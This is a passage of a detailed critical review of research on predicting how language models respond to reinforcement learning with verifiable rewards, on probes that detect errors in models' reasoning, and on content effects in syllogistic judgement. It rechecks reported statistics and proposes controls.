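A rank correlation of 96.43% means that SAL puts the seven models in the right order except for one swapped pair of neighbours. Each model in the pair is one place off, so Σd² is 2. With seven models, n(n² − 1) is 336, and the correlation is 1 − 12/336. The correlations on the individual benchmarks fit only if the swapped pair is Mistral and Llama, whose SAL scores are almost the same.

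A random ordering would do this well only 7 times in 5,040, so the association is unlikely to be due to chance. However, MATH500 accuracy before RLVR predicts the whole order correctly, and it does at least as well as SAL on each of the five benchmarks compared. The two predictors differ by only one pair in the ordering, which is too little to show that MATH500 accuracy is better, but there is no sign that SAL is better.

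On AMC 2023, verification does better than SAL and subgoals do equally well, so Wu and colleagues are wrong to say that SAL consistently outperforms the behavioural measures. Even the difficulty of the training problems, which has only three levels, has a rank correlation of about 85% with the final five-test average, about the same as GSM8K accuracy or verification.

The comparison leaves out GSM8K as an outcome, which favours SAL. MATH500's correlation can be perfect only if "average accuracy" means the average of the five tests without GSM8K, but the accuracies plotted against SAL, from about 20% to 55%, match the average of all six. Against the six-test average, the correlation falls to 89.3% for SAL and 96.4% for MATH500. On GSM8K alone, it falls to 46% and 54%. These last two figures should not be attributed entirely to the predictors, because three of the models had been trained on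 GSM8K problems and the others had not.

### Whether a score without labels is worth more

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that MATH500 accuracy is a strong predictor, but reply that measuring it takes a large set of problems from the same domain with known answers, while SAL needs no known answers. They conclude that SAL is "a more fundamental intrinsic signature of reasoning potential".

Anyone about to use RLVR already has problems with known answers, because the checker needs them. Setting 500 of them aside for a test takes very little effort, but SAL takes much more. For the largest Qwen model, training the SAE took about 60 hours and extracting the rules took about 50, on a machine with eight A100 processors. These times exclude writing the solutions and labelling.

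Even so, a score could be valuable if it worked in domains that have no answer key. RLVR as used here would not be possible there, but other kinds of training might be. Wu and colleagues tested SAL only on mathematics, so they have not shown that it would help in such domains.

A measurement also isn't more fundamental just because it needs no answer key. The number of parameters needs none either, and nobody would take it for the mechanism of reasoning. The claim needs evidence that SAL captures something about a model that its test results miss, and the results from the seven models provide none. MATH500 accuracy ranks the models in the same order as the five-test average, so SAL has no errors to correct. Compared with the six-test average, MATH500 accuracy makes one error, placing Llama below the smallest Qwen model when Llama finished slightly higher, and SAL makes the same error.

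### What seven models cannot separate

Within the Qwen family, larger models have higher SAL scores, higher MATH500 accuracy before RLVR and higher average accuracy after it. The four Qwen models, which are more than half of the sample, therefore can't show which of size, SAL score and initial accuracy matters for accuracy after RLVR.

Size doesn't explain the whole pattern. Llama is one of the largest of the seven models but finished near the bottom, and the rank correlation between size and the final five-test average is only about 22% across all seven. Among the four models of similar size, with seven or eight billion parameters, final accuracy follows the same order as SAL, with Qwen first, DeepSeek-Math second, and Mistral and Llama well behind.

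But these models were also pre-trained on different text, which could have raised both SAL and final accuracy in some of them. A model pre-trained on more mathematical text would also be better at maths before RLVR, which is the pattern in the MATH500 figures.

A useful test would need models whose skill before RLVR wrongly predicts their results afterwards. Zeng and colleagues had already published results for one. Qwen-2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen specialised for mathematics, scored 63.6% on MATH500 before RLVR, slightly below the ordinary Qwen-2.5-7B. After RLVR, its average across six tests was 59.5%, about four points above the ordinary model's. If its SAL were also clearly higher, SAL would have predicted this difference where MATH500 did not. Wu and colleagues did not include this model, although several they included were at least as large.

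The outcome being predicted is also a model's final performance, not its gain from RLVR. Qwen-2.5-7B already averaged 30.7% on the five tests before training, out of a final 47.9%. A measure that only tracks how good models were before training can therefore predict the outcome well. Qwen-2.5-1.5B gained 17.3 points on the five tests and Qwen-2.5-14B gained 15.8, although the larger model has a higher SAL. Across all seven models, SAL's rank correlation with the gain is about 82% on the five tests and 54% on all six, while MATH500 accuracy's is 86% and 50%.

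The gains are rough measurements, because on most of the tests Zeng and colleagues had the base models choose the most likely token at each step but sampled more randomly from the trained models. Models that do well before training also have less room to improve. The gains still matter, because the claim that SAL reveals what RLVR can draw out of a model is partly about how much the model improves, though a company choosing a base model may care most about its performance after training.

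Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no interventions. They also argue that switching features off is a poor way to find rules, because turning off "√" and "4" should stop the model from reaching "2" by that route, but "1 + 1" would still lead to it. That may be a good reason to use another method for finding rules, but they still need to test whether the separation between rules affects what happens in RLVR.

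Several controls would need no new reinforcement learning. One is to shuffle the labels among the rules at random and recompute SAL. The shuffled scores should be close to zero for every model, and if they still predicted final accuracy, the labels could not be the reason SAL predicts it. A stricter version would shuffle labels only among rules whose conclusions are about equally common, to check that SAL doesn't just reflect which patterns appear most often in maths solutions.

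Another control would compute SAL for all seven models on the same text, extending the swap of solutions between Qwen and Llama. If the ranking stayed about the same, the score would be much less likely to be an indirect measure of how well each model writes solutions, which MATH500 measures directly.

The test also needs to be run in a field other than mathematics, such as programming, with the rules, the training problems and the final exam all drawn from that field. Zeng and colleagues ran their trained models on tests of instruction following, general knowledge and graduate-level science. The average score on these tests has a rank correlation of about 85% with SAL and about 88% with MATH500 accuracy, but this mainly shows how far training in mathematics carries over.

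### Other ways of predicting the results

No independent replication of the SAL result seems to have appeared. Other researchers have looked for different predictors, several of which use a model's outputs instead of its activations.

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* compares checkpoints saved during pre-training. Checkpoints with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k after it. Differences between model families can't explain this pattern, because checkpoints from the same pre-training run share a size and design. The pattern supports the idea that pre-training matters, but also suggests that simple sampling can reveal much of the difference between checkpoints.

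Accuracy before RLVR is a less reliable guide to results afterwards when developers have first fine-tuned the model on worked examples. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) reports that repeating the same examples more often can raise a model's score before RLVR and lower its score afterwards. According to Qu's *Primitives and Paths* (2026), that paper found that pass@k with many attempts and the model's loss on held-out examples are better predictors.

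Zeng and colleagues saw a similar loss of potential when they fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on a general set of examples before reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, the model averaged 49.6% without fine-tuning, 44.6% with 20 steps of it, and 34.0% with 4,000 steps. These versions would make a good test of SAL because they share the same size and pre-training. If the score fell along with the final accuracy, differences in size or pre-training could not explain the relationship. The result also means that fine-tuning can considerably reduce the potential a model has after pre-training.

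Like SAL, the predictor proposed in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) needs no answer key. The paper trains a model on rewards that come from the model itself and counts the steps before those rewards stop matching correct answers. Models that last longer before this collapse tend to respond better to ordinary RLVR, and the step count predicted that response better than pass@k did. Measuring it requires some training, but no SAE and no labels for rules.

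*On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is the work closest to SAL. It shares the idea that a base model which can tell good from bad will do better after further training, but tests it on whole responses. For each task, one language model writes a response that meets every item on a list of criteria, then a version of similar length that violates some of them. A second model checks both. The score is the share of pairs in which the base model gives the better response the higher probability.

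The tasks cover medical advice, law and finance, complex instructions and creative writing, and the models range from 4 billion to a trillion parameters. On complex instructions, this score had a correlation of 0.91 with the performance of the finished models. Human reviewers agreed with the labels on 92 of 100 sampled pairs, so the labels are better supported than those behind SAL.

This gives some support to the general idea, although most of the finished models were instruction-tuned rather than trained with RLVR. In one check that did use reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B-Base had a higher score than the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Base and performed better after training. Size can't explain that result, but the two models come from different generations and may differ in many other ways. As with SAL, general quality could explain both the better judgement and the better final result.

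A predictor that scores only parts of solutions can also miss whether a model can combine them. In experiments with three small models, Qu found that a model could reliably carry out every component of a task and still fail to improve under reinforcement learning, because it never combined the components into a full solution. SAL is built from rules with one or two premises and doesn't measure whether a model can combine them into a correct answer.

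Predicting the gain on a single problem seems to be harder still. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) examines problems that a base model solves in at most 25 of 256 attempts. The gains on these problems were similar across independent training runs, and results from models already trained this way predicted them better than any signal available before training. A developer with access to earlier runs may find those results more useful than measuring the base model.

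*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives a reason for caution about all such formulas. In an artificial game, the outcome of training depended on the expected number of groups of attempts that included a success with a new kind of move. When that number was near the threshold, the outcome depended on chance, so a single run could mislead. A curve fitted to thirteen training set-ups predicted the result for a left-out set-up that lay between the others, but failed for lower learning rates and new model sizes. The SAL curve has passed only the first, easier kind of test, and it relies on a single published result for each of its seven models.

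## Probes that detect errors in a model's own reasoning

Probes trained on a model's own right and wrong solutions can test more directly whether its activations reflect a mistake in a particular solution. SAL can't show this because it compares kinds of rules.

Researchers first used probes on statements of fact. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained small neural networks to separate true statements from false ones using a language model's activations. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, did something similar without labels, by looking for a direction in the activations along which a statement and its negation get opposite scores. Errors in reasoning are harder to detect because a solution can contain a dozen claims, and any of them can be wrong.

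### A probe for wrong answers

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Qwen2.5-3B had to work out how much milk a farmer collects in a week from 52 cows that each give 5 litres a day. The model correctly got 260 litres a day, then multiplied by 30 instead of 7 and answered 7,800. It rated its confidence at 5 out of 5, but a probe on its activations put the probability of an error at 0.932.

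To build the probe, Yuan and colleagues had the model solve 100 problems from MATH500, once each, and recorded the activations h at the last token of each solution. They then fitted a logistic regression, which is a linear probe that converts its score into a probability:

$$p(\text{error}\mid h)=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. "Error" means only that the final answer is wrong, so the probe doesn't learn where a solution went wrong, and a faulty solution that happens to reach the right answer counts as correct. The researchers chose the layer by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting the probe on four fifths of the problems and testing it on the rest. They also report a test on 200 new problems for five of the nine models.

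| Model | Problems solved (%) | AUROC in cross-validation | AUROC on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35 | 0.918 | 0.724 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53 | 0.953 | 0.956 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 39 | 0.936 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62 | 0.669 | 0.737 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 76 | 0.884 | 0.852 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46 | 0.703 | 0.811 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65 | 0.762 | – |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 53 | 0.956 | – |
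| Qwen2.5-72B | 33 | 0.977 | – |

The main result is an AUROC of about 0.95 for the probe on Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 0.674 for the model's stated confidence and 0.823 for checking whether five sampled solutions agreed. The cross-validation figures need more caution, since the score for Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 0.918 to 0.724 on new problems. The highest figure in the table, 0.977 for Qwen2.5-72B, comes from a probe that was not tested on new problems.

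It is also odd that Qwen2.5-72B solved only half as many problems as the 14-billion-parameter model from the same family. One possible reason is that Yuan and colleagues capped the step-by-step solutions at 512 tokens, and larger models may write longer ones. A solution cut off mid-calculation has no final answer, so it counts as wrong, and its last token looks nothing like the end of a finished solution, which would make it very easy for a probe to identify. Yuan and colleagues attribute the pattern of high and low scores to how models develop with size. They don't report how many solutions hit the limit, so it's unclear how much of the AUROC comes from detecting unfinished solutions.

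### How early and how hidden the signal is

Yuan and colleagues also applied a probe at the end of the first step, where it had an AUROC of 0.787 for Qwen2.5-3B. They describe this as 98% of the performance on the full solution, but that comparison uses a sample of 89 solutions on which the full-solution probe scored only 0.800, rather than 0.95. They don't explain the drop. The 95% confidence interval for the first-step AUROC is 0.634 to 0.840, so the early signal is probably real, but its strength is uncertain.

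They then trained a classifier on the text of the first step, and it scored 0.590. They interpret the gap of about 0.20 as information that the model has but conceals. However, the text classifier only weighs which words appear, so it couldn't recognise an error such as a week having 30 days. It also had no access to the question, whereas the activations at the end of the first step carry information from the question, including signs of how hard it is. A capable language model reading the question and the first step together would have made a fairer comparison.

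Qwen2.5-3B's stated confidence gives a little information about whether its solutions are correct. On a scale from 1 to 5, it averaged 4.55 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for correct ones. But about 65% of the wrong solutions had both a confidence of at least 4 and a probe score above 0.5, which shows that the ratings are a poor guide to the model's errors. The word "conceals" also suggests that the model has access to the information when it writes the rating and leaves it out, which none of the experiments tested.

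### Hard problems or faulty solutions

A probe can get a high AUROC without detecting any errors. Suppose a model always solves ten easy problems and fails ten hard ones. A probe that only recognises hard problems would rank all the failures above all the successes and get an AUROC of 1.

To control for this, one has to compare right and wrong solutions to the same problem. Yuan and colleagues sampled five solutions to each of 50 problems and kept the problems with mixed results. They report the difference as *Cohen's d*, the gap between the two average probe scores divided by their standard deviation. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, d converts to an AUROC by

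$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Model | Problems with mixed results | d | Equivalent AUROC | AUROC across new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.956 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.737 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.811 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 18 | 0.13 | 0.54 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14 | −0.30 | 0.42 | 0.852 |

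The paper's text gives a range of 0.55 to 0.83 for d, but its table has no value above 0.69 and one as low as 0.13. For the DeepSeek model, the wrong solutions scored as less likely to contain an error than the correct ones, though 14 problems are too few to establish much.

For Qwen2.5-3B, the model behind the headline result, the AUROC falls from 0.956 to about 0.65 within a problem. An AUROC of 0.956 would correspond to a d of about 2.4, more than four times the within-problem value. Some of that fall may be unavoidable, because mistakes could be subtler on problems that a model gets right only some of the time. Still, much of the headline result seems to depend on which problem the model was solving. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) makes the same objection to this paper and to most similar work, and points out that the first-step result has no control for difficulty.

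Other experiments suggest that a moderate signal remains after controlling for question difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compared 73 pairs of attempts, each pair with one right and one wrong attempt at the same question, before either answer appeared in the text. A probe on the hidden states had an AUROC of 0.740, while token probabilities and features of the question did no better than chance. Across different questions, adding the hidden states improved on those simpler measures by only about 0.05. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) also found an early signal after balancing its sample for difficulty, which is a looser control than comparing answers to the same question.

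### Information that is present and information that is used

A successful probe shows that information is *present* in the activations, but not that the model *uses* it. If the model's later computation depends on the information, changing it should change what the model writes. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) draws this distinction for its own probes. Yuan and colleagues tried to exploit their signal in four ways and concluded from the failures that it is "diagnostic, not causal", meaning that it can help detect errors but not correct them.

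Two of the four experiments don't test whether the model uses the signal. In one of them, Yuan and colleagues sampled several solutions and kept the one with the lowest error score from the probe. With 12 samples, Qwen2.5-3B reached 62% accuracy with this method, 56% with a random choice and 75% with majority voting, which takes the most common answer. Qwen2.5-7B reached 70% with the probe, 72% with a random choice and 75% with majority voting. Averaged over both models and three sample sizes, the probe was only 1.5 points more accurate than random choice. For about 90% of the problems, at least one of the 12 solutions was correct, so better selection could have raised accuracy a great deal.

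In the other, they asked each model to revise its solutions. Revising every solution lowered accuracy by 3 points in both models, and keeping whichever version the probe scored higher left accuracy unchanged. Even when the researchers requested revisions only for solutions they knew to be wrong, accuracy rose by just 1 point. A perfect probe would have helped very little, because these models were bad at correcting themselves.

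Steering does test whether the signal affects the model. Yuan and colleagues took the probe's weights as an "error direction" ŵ and subtracted the activation's component along it while the model wrote:

$$h' = h-\alpha\,(h\cdot\hat w)\,\hat w$$

Setting α = 1 removes the component, and larger values push the activation in the opposite direction. Accuracy for Qwen2.5-3B started at 53%, reached 56% at best and fell to 47% at α = 8. Accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B rose from 60% to 64% at α = 8.

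These changes are too small and irregular to show a benefit. They also don't show that the signal is unused, since other directions may still carry the same information after one is removed. In addition, the code printed in the paper fits the probe to activations rescaled to a common spread, but applies the resulting direction to the original activations, where it no longer matches what the probe measures. Yuan and colleagues describe the code as simplified, so the experiment may have avoided this problem.

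They regard activation patching as their strongest test. They took problems that the model solved on some attempts but not others, and replaced the activations from a wrong attempt with those from a correct one, or blended the two. For Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy fell from 65% to 35% with full replacement and to 0% with an equal blend. For Qwen2.5-7B, full replacement left accuracy at 33% and an equal blend lowered it to 7%.

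In both models, the equal blend did more damage than full replacement with the correct activation. If only a signal of correctness mattered, adding more of the correct activation should never be worse than adding less. The blend probably did more damage because averaging activations from two different solutions can create a state that the model never normally produces. Yuan and colleagues report that the patched states were incompatible with the surrounding computation. An intervention that destroys coherent writing would lower accuracy whether or not the model used the error signal, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show whether it did.

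The same experiment included a gentler intervention, subtracting the error direction, and its result fits the conclusion less well. Accuracy rose from 33% to 47% for Qwen2.5-7B, but stayed at 65% or fell slightly for Qwen2.5-3B. The Qwen2.5-7B percentages are consistent with a sample of 15 problems. If that was the sample, the model got only two more problems right, and the test was too small to show whether steering works.

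*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar practical result from a more careful experiment. The researchers trained a model with only 3 million parameters on a version of Countdown that lets it explicitly return to an earlier state. Given 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, for example, 6 × 75 = 450 leads to a dead end, while 10 × 50 = 500 allows 500 − 75 = 425. A program can check every state, so the researchers know exactly when the target is still reachable.

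By the end of a solution, probes predicted whether the final answer was correct with an AUROC of about 0.94. Nwadike and colleagues then steered the model along directions from three sources: the probes, the difference between average activations in correct and incorrect cases, and an optimiser that searched directly for vectors that made correct answers more likely. They varied the position, the part of the network and the strength of the steering. In the main comparisons across the model's attention heads, steering corrected at most 5 of 256 answers, and the settings that did so also made 3 or 4 correct answers wrong.

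The optimised vectors failed too, so a probe finding the wrong direction can't be the only problem. Steering changed the length of the solutions and how often the model backtracked, but it didn't reliably improve the answers. This makes it more likely that adding a single vector is a poor way to correct reasoning, though the result comes from a tiny model trained for one game and may not carry over to larger ones.

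A fairly simple explanation is that a direction separating right from wrong solutions doesn't specify the right answer. In the milk problem, lowering the error signal wouldn't by itself supply the number 7. By contrast, *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) improved counting in a small model that processes images and text by steering along a probe's directions, with random directions as a control. But that experiment pushed the model from the number it had given toward the true number, so the researchers supplied the correct answer through their choice of direction.

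### Where the signals have been useful

A correctness signal can be useful despite the failures that Yuan and colleagues reported. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used one to decide when a model should stop reasoning. Models trained to write long chains of reasoning often reach an answer and then continue checking it or trying other approaches. Zhang and colleagues applied a small probe to each intermediate answer and ended the reasoning once the estimated probability that the answer was correct passed a threshold.

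DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B solved 88.6% of MATH problems without early stopping. Stopping early at a threshold of 0.85 cut tokens by about 24% and lowered accuracy to 88.2%, while a threshold of 0.9 cut them by 19% with no loss of accuracy. Stopping every problem after the same number of intermediate answers was up to 5 percentage points less accurate for a similar saving. Difficulty may explain some of this success too, since a probe that only recognised easy problems could safely stop early on those. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used a probe that predicted the answer choice itself and reports a larger saving on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where stopping early cut tokens by 68% and kept 97% of the original performance.

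Choosing among solutions to one problem is a stricter test, and it seems to need different training. Yuan and colleagues trained their probe on one solution per problem, so the training data never included both a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem, and the probe could do well by learning to recognize hard problems. Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, instead sampled 64 solutions for each training problem and trained a small network to score each problem's correct solutions above its incorrect ones. The network takes as input the hidden states at the end of each reasoning step.

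For Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, versions of this network had an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.72 among solutions to the same problem, while a similarly small network that read only the text had 0.52. Choosing the best of eight solutions with the hidden-state network gave 86% to 87% accuracy, compared with 82% for the text network. Training on more problems helped, which supports the idea that Yuan and colleagues' probe selected poorly partly because of its training data.

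The gains are still modest. Li and Zhu also compared their method with measures that need little computation, such as solution length and token probability, choosing the best one for each setting after seeing the results. Their network outperformed that measure in 12 of 16 settings, but never by more than 2.4 points. On MATH500, its AUROC within a problem was only about 0.54 to 0.66 for models that didn't write a long deliberation first. It rose to 0.88 for Qwen3-4B with deliberation, but only when the network was given just the answer written afterwards. Li and Zhu also didn't compare their method with majority voting, which beat the probe in Yuan and colleagues' experiment.

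Majority voting is hard to beat because it uses every sampled answer, whereas choosing the answer with the highest probe score can let one confident mistake by the probe decide the outcome. In *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (2026), picking the highest-scoring solution was on average more than 10 points less accurate than a majority vote weighted by the same scores. On factual questions, *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found little difference between choosing by probe and voting. With 32 answers from Qwen3-14B, the probe scored 77.8% and voting 77.1% on one set of questions, and the probe scored 45.8% and voting 49.2% on another.

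*Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (2026) uses a signal of this kind to decide when to steer the model. In its early experiments, steering corrected some wrong answers but made some right ones wrong. The method therefore steers only when a separate classifier predicts from the activations on the prompt that the model will fail. That classifier had an AUROC of 0.83 on competition problems. It makes its prediction before the model has written anything, so it must be relying on how likely the model is to fail that problem rather than detecting a mistake in the solution.

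### What the probes imply about base models

Yuan and colleagues' probe works better in Llama-3.1-8B (0.811) than in Qwen2.5-7B (0.737), whereas Qwen scores far higher on SAL. These results may not conflict, because the two measurements probably come from different kinds of model. Yuan and colleagues never state whether they used base or instruction-tuned versions, but they put every prompt in a chat format, and their Llama model solved 46% of the problems. Zeng and colleagues found that the base version solved only 13.6% of MATH500. Prompts can change such scores considerably, but a gap that large strongly suggests an instruction-tuned model.

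The order is uncertain even for the models they tested, because with 200 problems per model, the difference of 0.07 is only about one and a half standard errors. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite order among models fine-tuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, where a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model generally gave a stronger signal on mathematics than an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Neither paper ranks base models, so their results can't confirm or refute the SAL ranking.

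The probes also provide little support for the claim that the separation comes from pre-training. Zhang and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of the same base model fine-tuned on long worked reasoning. The probe performed much worse on the Instruct model. They infer that training on long reasoning strengthened the signal, but say its precise origin remains unclear. The two models also write very different kinds of solution, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

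Yuan and colleagues present DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as evidence about models trained with reinforcement learning (RL), but according to Zhang and colleagues, models in this series learned by imitating the output of an RL-trained model rather than through RL themselves. Testing what reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does to an error signal requires probing the same model before and after RLVR, as Bangera and Gupta did.

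### Dependence on subject and wording

A probe trained on one subject should work on others if the model has a single, general representation of error. Yuan and colleagues tried their mathematics probe on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and got an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.55. Probes trained on ARC itself reached 0.54 and 0.69 on new questions, so the signal there was weak even without a change of subject. Zhang and colleagues found that probes transferred well between GSM8K and MATH. Their GSM8K probe had an AUROC of only 0.56 on logic puzzles, but the probe trained on logic puzzles reached 0.74 on MATH. The representations of error in different subjects seem to overlap only partly.

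A probe can also fail on new material because it learned the wrong pattern, even if the model represents the material well. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training a new probe for each kind of material. They altered the form of true and false statements with typos, stray punctuation, unusual word order or translation into French and Spanish, and tested ten models, one of them explicitly a base model. If the new probes also did worse, the true and false statements must have become harder to separate in the activations themselves.

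In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the AUROC on simple true-or-false statements started at 0.96 or higher and fell as the wording became less familiar. Haller and colleagues measured unfamiliarity by *perplexity*, which is high when a model assigns low probability to the words of a text. The decline was about as steep for questions the model had answered correctly in their original form. It appeared across model families, ranging from very slight in Gemma-3 4B to severe in Llama-3.1-70B.

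Earlier work had found that probes of the kind Azaria and Mitchell used failed on negated statements, but a new probe trained on those statements worked about as well as before negation. The earlier failure therefore came from the probe, since the model's activations still separated true statements from false ones. Translation showed the reverse pattern, lowering the AUROC sharply without making the text measurably less familiar.

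Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is shallow and tied to particular wordings. Part of the decline could instead arise because heavy typos make a statement hard to understand and machine translation can change its meaning. The experiment also tested isolated facts, and the results might differ for steps in a proof. Still, it shows that a high AUROC on clean textbook sentences doesn't establish that a model separates sound from unsound knowledge in general. A model could distinguish the correct formula for the area of a circle from a wrong one in the usual phrasing, but do so much less reliably when the formula appears in an unfamiliar form.

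## Whether models separate valid inference from believable content

People tend to accept an argument if they believe its conclusion, even when the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. Language models do this too. Researchers call this influence of subject matter on logical judgement a *content effect*. The effect matters for SAL because a model that tracks what sounds familiar can look as if it recognises sound inference.

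To separate logic from knowledge, experimenters use *syllogisms*, arguments with two premises and a conclusion, and vary validity and plausibility independently. This gives four kinds of argument:

| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All things that have fins can swim. Dolphins have fins. Therefore, dolphins can swim. | All things that have fins live in the desert. Dolphins have fins. Therefore, dolphins live in the desert. |
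| Invalid | All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore, roses are flowers. | All flowers need water. Cats need water. Therefore, cats are flowers. |

The desert and rose arguments come from *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Maraia, Valentino and colleagues, 2026). The two arguments in each row have the same form, so someone judging by logic alone would treat them alike. Judging only by the conclusions would give the right answer for the swimming dolphins and the cats but the wrong answer for the other two.

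Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, turn this comparison into a score. If A is a model's accuracy on one kind of argument, the content effect is

$$\mathrm{CE}=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(A_{\text{valid, plausible}}-A_{\text{valid, implausible}})+(A_{\text{invalid, implausible}}-A_{\text{invalid, plausible}})\right]$$

A conclusion counts as plausible if it is true in the real world. The score is 0 if plausibility makes no difference to the verdicts and 1 if it determines every verdict.

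### How large the effect is

*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues, 2022), an early study of these effects, compared models with people. Both did well on simple inferences whatever the content. Both were less accurate on syllogisms, and did much better when the conclusion's believability matched the argument's validity. Most of the models still responded to the syllogisms' logical structure.

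Since then the effect has almost disappeared in some models. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models and found that 12 did better when logic and belief agreed. The average gap across all 14 was 10.8 percentage points. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct scored 82% when they agreed and 35% when they conflicted. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 100% and 98.6%, and the open model GPT-OSS-20B scored 99.2% and 98.4%. Size alone doesn't explain the improvement, because Llama 3.3 70B Instruct still had a gap of 32 points. All of these models had received further training after pre-training.

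The same is true of the ten models that Bertolazzi and colleagues tested, which came from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and had 4 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers built 1,280 syllogisms covering all 64 possible combinations of premises, and measured accuracy on the 30% of them that they had set aside for testing. Some of the accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Model and prompt | Valid, plausible | Valid, implausible | Invalid, plausible | Invalid, implausible | CE |
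|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, direct answer | 100.0 | 28.7 | 80.8 | 93.1 | 0.418 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, direct answer | 100.0 | 60.9 | 67.5 | 98.0 | 0.348 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, step by step | 98.7 | 93.1 | 86.7 | 100.0 | 0.095 |
| Gemma3-27B-it, direct answer | 98.7 | 74.7 | 81.7 | 94.1 | 0.182 |
| Qwen3-32B, direct answer | 96.0 | 89.7 | 85.8 | 92.2 | 0.063 |

Even the strongly biased models respond to validity. When Qwen2.5-32B answered directly, it accepted all the valid arguments with plausible conclusions, but only about a third of the invalid arguments with plausible conclusions. Changing an argument's validity shifted the acceptance rate by 59 to 68 percentage points, while changing the plausibility of its conclusion shifted the rate by 31 to 39.

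### One direction for two judgements

Bertolazzi and colleagues then looked for the source of the bias in the activations. They recorded the activations at the last token before each verdict, averaged them over the arguments that the model called valid and over those it called invalid, and took the difference at each layer l:

$$v^{l}_{\text{validity}}=\mu^{l}_{\text{valid}}-\mu^{l}_{\text{invalid}}$$

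They computed a plausibility direction by showing the models single statements with no premises, asking whether each was true, and subtracting the average activation for "false" from the average activation for "true".

The two directions were fairly similar. In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the two models the paper presents in detail, their cosine similarity averaged between 0.48 and 0.64 over the layers where steering worked well. Identical directions have a cosine similarity of 1, and perpendicular ones have 0. As controls, the researchers extracted directions for whether a request is harmless and for whether one term is broader than another. Neither control's similarity to the validity direction was above 0.13.

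Steering experiments showed that the overlap affects the models' verdicts. While a model judged whether syllogisms were valid, the researchers added or subtracted the plausibility direction, whichever opposed its original verdict. In nine of the ten models, this flipped more than 75% of verdicts at the most effective layer. Steering with the validity direction also flipped judgements of truth. In the smallest Qwen3 model, using one task's direction on the other task flipped only about half of the verdicts.

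The shared direction should be interpreted cautiously for two reasons. First, Bertolazzi and colleagues sorted the activations by the model's own verdicts, including the wrong ones. The accuracies in the table imply that about 67% of the test arguments Qwen2.5-32B called valid had plausible conclusions, compared with 38% of those it called invalid. A direction computed from groups like these will contain some plausibility even if the model represents validity separately, which also makes it less surprising that models with more similar directions have larger content effects. Second, that relationship is modest. The fitted slope of 0.557 implies that increasing the similarity from 0.48 to 0.64 raises the content effect by about 0.09, whereas asking for a direct answer instead of step-by-step reasoning raises it by 0.19.

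The other reason is that step-by-step reasoning removed most of the bias without making the directions significantly less similar. The sorting problem therefore can't account for all of the similarity, and a model can have overlapping directions and still judge validity well. One explanation is that both tasks end in a common signal for "this is right", which the model uses after it has worked out the answer. The controls don't rule this out, because neither harmlessness nor the breadth of a term is about correctness. A direction for whether a word is spelled correctly would be a better control.

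### Whether steering can remove the bias

Bertolazzi and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias by adding the difference between a model's average activations on the validity task and on the plausibility task. In Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072, but accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. The model made about as many mistakes, but they depended less on plausibility. For Qwen3-14B, the paper reports accuracy rising from 86.5% to 96.7%. Elsewhere, it gives 96.7% as the model's accuracy with step-by-step reasoning, so the figure may be a copying error.

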